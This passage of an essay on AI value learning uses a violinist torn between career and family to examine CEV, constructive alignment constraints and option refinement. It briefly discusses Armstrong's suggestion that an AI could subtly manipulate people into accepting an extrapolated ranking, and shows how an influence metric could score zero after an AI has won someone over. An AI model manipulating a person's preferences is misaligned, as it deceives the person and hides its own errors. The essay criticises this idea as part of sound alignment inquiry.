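Her meta-preferences may not be much help either. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. After a good concert, Mira might sincerely say that people should always follow their strongest feeling, but she would hardly want an extrapolator to weight all her other preferences by that remark.

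Armstrong acknowledges that people tend to answer "no" when a machine tells them what they really prefer. He suggests involving them in the construction, and even wonders if an AI with a safe enough utility function might subtly manipulate them into accepting the result. Manipulating Mira would remove the last sign that the AI had got her wrong. If her "no" means only that she dislikes being told, the AI can involve her more. But it may mean that there was no ranking for the AI to report, and the AI would have to take that possibility seriously before trying to win her over.

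### Coherence and later approval

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats alignment as the problem of controlling an AI's influence on preferences over time. It would limit how an AI may change people, without requiring the AI to compute a complete ranking. It divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Two of its constraints seem to favour settling.

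*Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers. The AI adds up their disagreement over time as D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ and so on, where Dₜ is the amount of disagreement at time t and γ is at most 1, so later conflict can count for less. It may follow only policies that keep the total under a set limit. Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who works to support her family but works so much that the family suffers. She could restore coherence by changing the practical goal.

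Mira's two ideals belong to the same layer, so a measure of disagreement between layers can miss the conflict between them. Suppose her identity and her short-term wants are each evenly split between P and F. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one measure that Kanwal and Tran suggest, is then zero because the layers match. If the AI strengthened her artist ideal until her identity favoured P by 90 to 10, while her wants stayed evenly split, the divergence would rise to about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. It would return to zero once the AI had shifted her wants to match. A score of zero can therefore mean either that Mira is torn at every level or that the AI has won her over at every level.

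If the sum also counted conflict within a layer, it would include conflict Mira already had, so she might exceed the limit before the AI had done anything. The AI could then comply only by weakening one of her ideals.

*Reflective endorsement* requires that the person, looking back at the end of some period, wouldn't much prefer a change that had been readily available. It has the same problem as Gauguin's choice, since each life may lead Mira to approve of it. The verdict also depends on when one asks. She might reject P after a homesick first month and endorse it after ten years. Kanwal and Tran recognise this and mention that one could require approval over a longer window.

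They present all this as a sketch, don't set the limits and haven't tested it. One of their constraints weighs against settling a conflict. When a person's preferences are uncertain, unstable or in conflict, the AI should protect her future options instead of committing strongly to one estimate of what she wants.

### Preserving both ideals

The case for preserving Mira's conflict is strongest if she endorses it, because an AI that permanently ranked her ideals would then be working against her wish about who to be. Settling the conflict could partly accommodate that wish by giving a high score to lives in which she still cares about both ideals. But the score would contain little information about what caring about both involves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values. A full description of each ideal would include that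 a devoted daughter calls on ordinary Tuesdays as well as on birthdays, and an AI that kept this description could help Mira do so from Vienna.

If she doesn't endorse the conflict, preserving it could be cruel. An assistant shouldn't keep reviving an ideal that someone exhausted by the conflict has asked for help in letting go. So the AI has to ask her first whether she endorses the conflict. If she is ambivalent about that too, leaving both ideals alone for now seems wiser, because she can give one up later more easily than she can recover one that the AI has removed.

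Preserving also needs a limit, or the AI might never let Mira change. People's ideals fade and grow without anyone's interference, and many people regard such growth as part of who they are. Kanwal and Tran's constraint of *bounded influence* could allow for this. It limits how far and how fast her preferences under the AI's policy may diverge from how they would develop under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. Her attachment to home could then weaken in Vienna, as long as the AI wasn't speeding this up.

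As written, though, the constraint compares only average preferences, which leaves a gap that matters for divided people. Suppose that each of Mira's ideals would have a strength of 10 under the baseline. An AI that tossed a coin and turned her into a pure artist (20 and 0) or a pure daughter (0 and 20) would leave the average at 10 and 10, so by this measure it would have no influence on her. To protect Mira, the AI would have to compare the whole range of people she might become.

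### What CEV leaves open

CEV contains several instructions for volitions that don't yield one answer. Where humanity's course is hard to predict, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open and wait for our decision. He was writing about humankind's future, so applying this to one woman's career is an extension. He also wanted a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way when spread and muddle grow too high. That is a sensible precaution for a machine about to reshape the world, but an assistant that shut down whenever Mira was torn couldn't help her even with simple tasks like buying strings.

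Arbital proposes a more selective rule, under which the AI should ignore the places where volitions fail to cohere and act on the rest. It would stop people from being turned into paperclips, which hardly anybody wants, but would not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. If the extrapolation showed no agreement even about paperclips, its designers should suspect their method.

In an online comment in August 2008, Yudkowsky denied ever having said that extrapolation leads to a single outcome. He wrote that the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself" where there are several "attractors", meaning stable points at which reflection could end. "Satisficing" here means good enough. For example, reflection could have several stable endings for someone who values the feeling of heat in her mouth but doesn't know that chillies and hot soup cause it in different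 ways. Once she learns this, she might value spiciness, warmth, both or neither, without making any mistake.

The comment fits Mira well if P and F are both good enough. It doesn't cover how long the AI should keep both open or what it may give up to do so.

### Whether ambivalent people would count for less

CEV's draft rules for combining people's wishes could work against those who are divided, because muddled opposition would count for less. Suppose most people favoured a plan to have the AI make everyone's ideals consistent. Mira opposes it, but on bad nights she longs for the relief it would bring. Her opposition looks muddled, so the rule would discount it, and divided people like her would have the least power to stop a plan that would change them most.

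In the same essay, however, Yudkowsky demoted these rules after realising that he had confused describing a pleasant world to live in with designing the first process that works out what people want. He reclassified the rules as part of the description, and said they might appear in the first process only if they didn't make it too hard to improve. So the discount isn't a fixed feature of CEV. But removing it wouldn't guarantee ambivalent people an equal say, because the formula would still look for places where wishes cohere.

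Measuring muddle one topic at a time would help, and the draft rules already seem to allow it. Mira is muddled about where to live, but she may be perfectly clear that nobody should remove one of her ideals without asking her. Her wish on that topic should count in full.

### What every ranking supports

If the AI leaves the choice open, it can still check each life for hidden problems and warn Mira against the office job, since nearly any ranking she would accept supports doing both. It could also ask the orchestra whether she could start later.

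A strict version of the rule would allow much less. A stairlift for her father makes both lives easier, but if the money would otherwise buy a better bow, the stairlift might be a loss under a ranking that puts music far ahead. Almost any help takes time or money from something else. Kanwal and Tran describe a similar difficulty with a criterion that Carroll and colleagues proposed for people whose preferences change. It selects policies that are at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might have. Inaction always passes, and they think the criterion would often lead to it in practice. The AI could find more agreement by considering steps together, such as a stairlift now and a bow next year. It could also disregard rankings that Mira herself finds absurd, though somebody has to decide which those are.

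### Refining the options first

Another way to find agreement is to describe the options in more detail. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) imagine an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, but until they discover this, it looks as if one can gain only at the other's expense.

They prove that someone choosing alone should also expect to gain from this. Suppose Mira rates "performing abroad" at 6, the average of two versions she hasn't yet told apart. Living in Vienna all year is worth 4 to her, and playing from October to May and spending summers at home is worth 8. Once she distinguishes them, she can choose the 8. The proof assumes that she doesn't expect further thought to raise or lower her overall rating of performing abroad, that she thinks the versions might differ in value,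 and that thinking has no downside.

This example uses a single scale, which Mira lacks. London and Mohseni therefore extend the argument to someone who has two values and no settled way of trading them off. They also include people who think doing so is *wrong*, as Mira might if she refused to weigh her parents against her career. In their model, refining an option can reveal a version that is at least as good as everything else by both values and better by one. Mira could then choose that version without ranking her values.

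Suppose P scores 9 for music and 3 for home life, and F the reverse. If a fifth of what Mira calls P were a version scoring 10 and 10, and the rest scored 8.75 and 1.25, the averages would still be 9 and 3. The 10 and 10 version would beat F on both values. London and Mohseni show that such a discovery has a probability above zero as long as she hasn't ruled it out. This guarantees little, because the probability might be one in a million. It would be remarkable for Mira to find an orchestra that let her perform at the highest level and live with her parents, and even then she would have to decide whose motives to cultivate.

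Refining her ideals may be more promising. "Devoted daughter" could mean someone who comes whenever her parents need her, or someone who never wishes she were elsewhere. Mira might find on reflection that she only ever admired the first kind. She would then have less reason to be ashamed of her ambition, although she would still have to choose where to live. Her refined ideal would be a more precise version of a commitment she already had, which is the kind of change London and Mohseni have in mind.

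They also ask when to stop deliberating. If each round of thought brings a fixed loss and a smaller gain than the one before, a person should continue only while the expected gain is at least as large as the loss. With gains of 4, 2 and 1 and a loss of 1.5 a round, she should stop after two rounds. Mira can't measure these gains on a single scale, but the AI could stop when another round wouldn't be worthwhile on any ranking she accepts. Her loss also isn't fixed, because it jumps on the day the orchestra's offer expires.

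### When an option is about to close

Suppose the orchestra wants an answer by Friday and won't extend the deadline. Mira's rankings disagree about P and F, so an AI that acts only when they agree does nothing, and she loses P when the deadline passes. The AI could recommend that she sign and resign later if necessary, but this would damage the orchestra's trust in her and take a place from another violinist. A settled ranking would at least have given an answer in time, though perhaps an arbitrary one.

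Illness can close an option just as suddenly. If Mira's mother has only a few months to live, even rankings that put music first might support going home for those months, since another orchestra may hold auditions next year. They might not support it if the only audition Mira will ever get falls within those months.

The AI should not always protect whichever option is about to disappear, because some part of Mira's life will nearly always be urgent. Under that rule, the course of her life would come to depend on other people's timetables. She would give more time to a conductor who sets short deadlines than to a patient one, and less to a parent who never complains than to one who does.

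The AI should put the decision to Mira while she still has time to make it, and warn her that not replying also counts as an answer. She can leave instructions for times when nobody can reach her. People who can't rank two lives can often agree on what should happen if they haven't decided. Mira might, for example, instruct the AI to accept any offer she can withdraw from within a month. That instruction would have some of the influence that a default has in bargaining, so she should be the one to give it.

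### The cost of going back and forth

An AI that treats both P and F as permissible could also do damage by alternating between them. Suppose Mira's values allow the weightings in both Model A, which leans slightly towards home life, and Model B, which leans slightly towards music. Suppose also that each move lowers her score on both values by half a point, because she loses rehearsals, deposits and people's patience.

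| Where she is | Music | Home life | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, at the start | 9 | 3 | 5.70 | 6.30 |
| F, after one move | 2.5 | 8.5 | 5.80 | 5.20 |
| P, after two moves | 8 | 2 | 4.70 | 5.30 |

The first move is permissible because it is better under Model A, and the second because it is better under Model B. Yet Mira ends up back where she began, but with less music and less home life, so she is worse off under every weighting. Another round trip would be permissible for the same reasons and would lower her score on each value by another point.

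Settling would prevent this. Under Model A alone she would move home and stay there, and under Model B alone she would never leave Vienna. But the AI can also avoid the loss without settling on one ranking, if it keeps track of what she has given up. It could refuse to choose on its own initiative any option that every admissible ranking places below one she has already given up. Once she was home, it wouldn't book her return to a worse version of her old life in Vienna. But if her mother recovered or the orchestra offered her solos, the scores would change and the AI would have to compare the lives again.

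Such a rule should bind the AI, not Mira. She may still decide to go back, and the AI should then show her what she would lose and book the train. The rule matters more for the diary, where she doesn't see most of the decisions. An assistant that favoured rehearsals one week and family lunches the next could defend every entry. But by the end of the year, Mira might have missed enough rehearsals to lose her seat in the orchestra and enough lunches that her parents had stopped laying a place for her.
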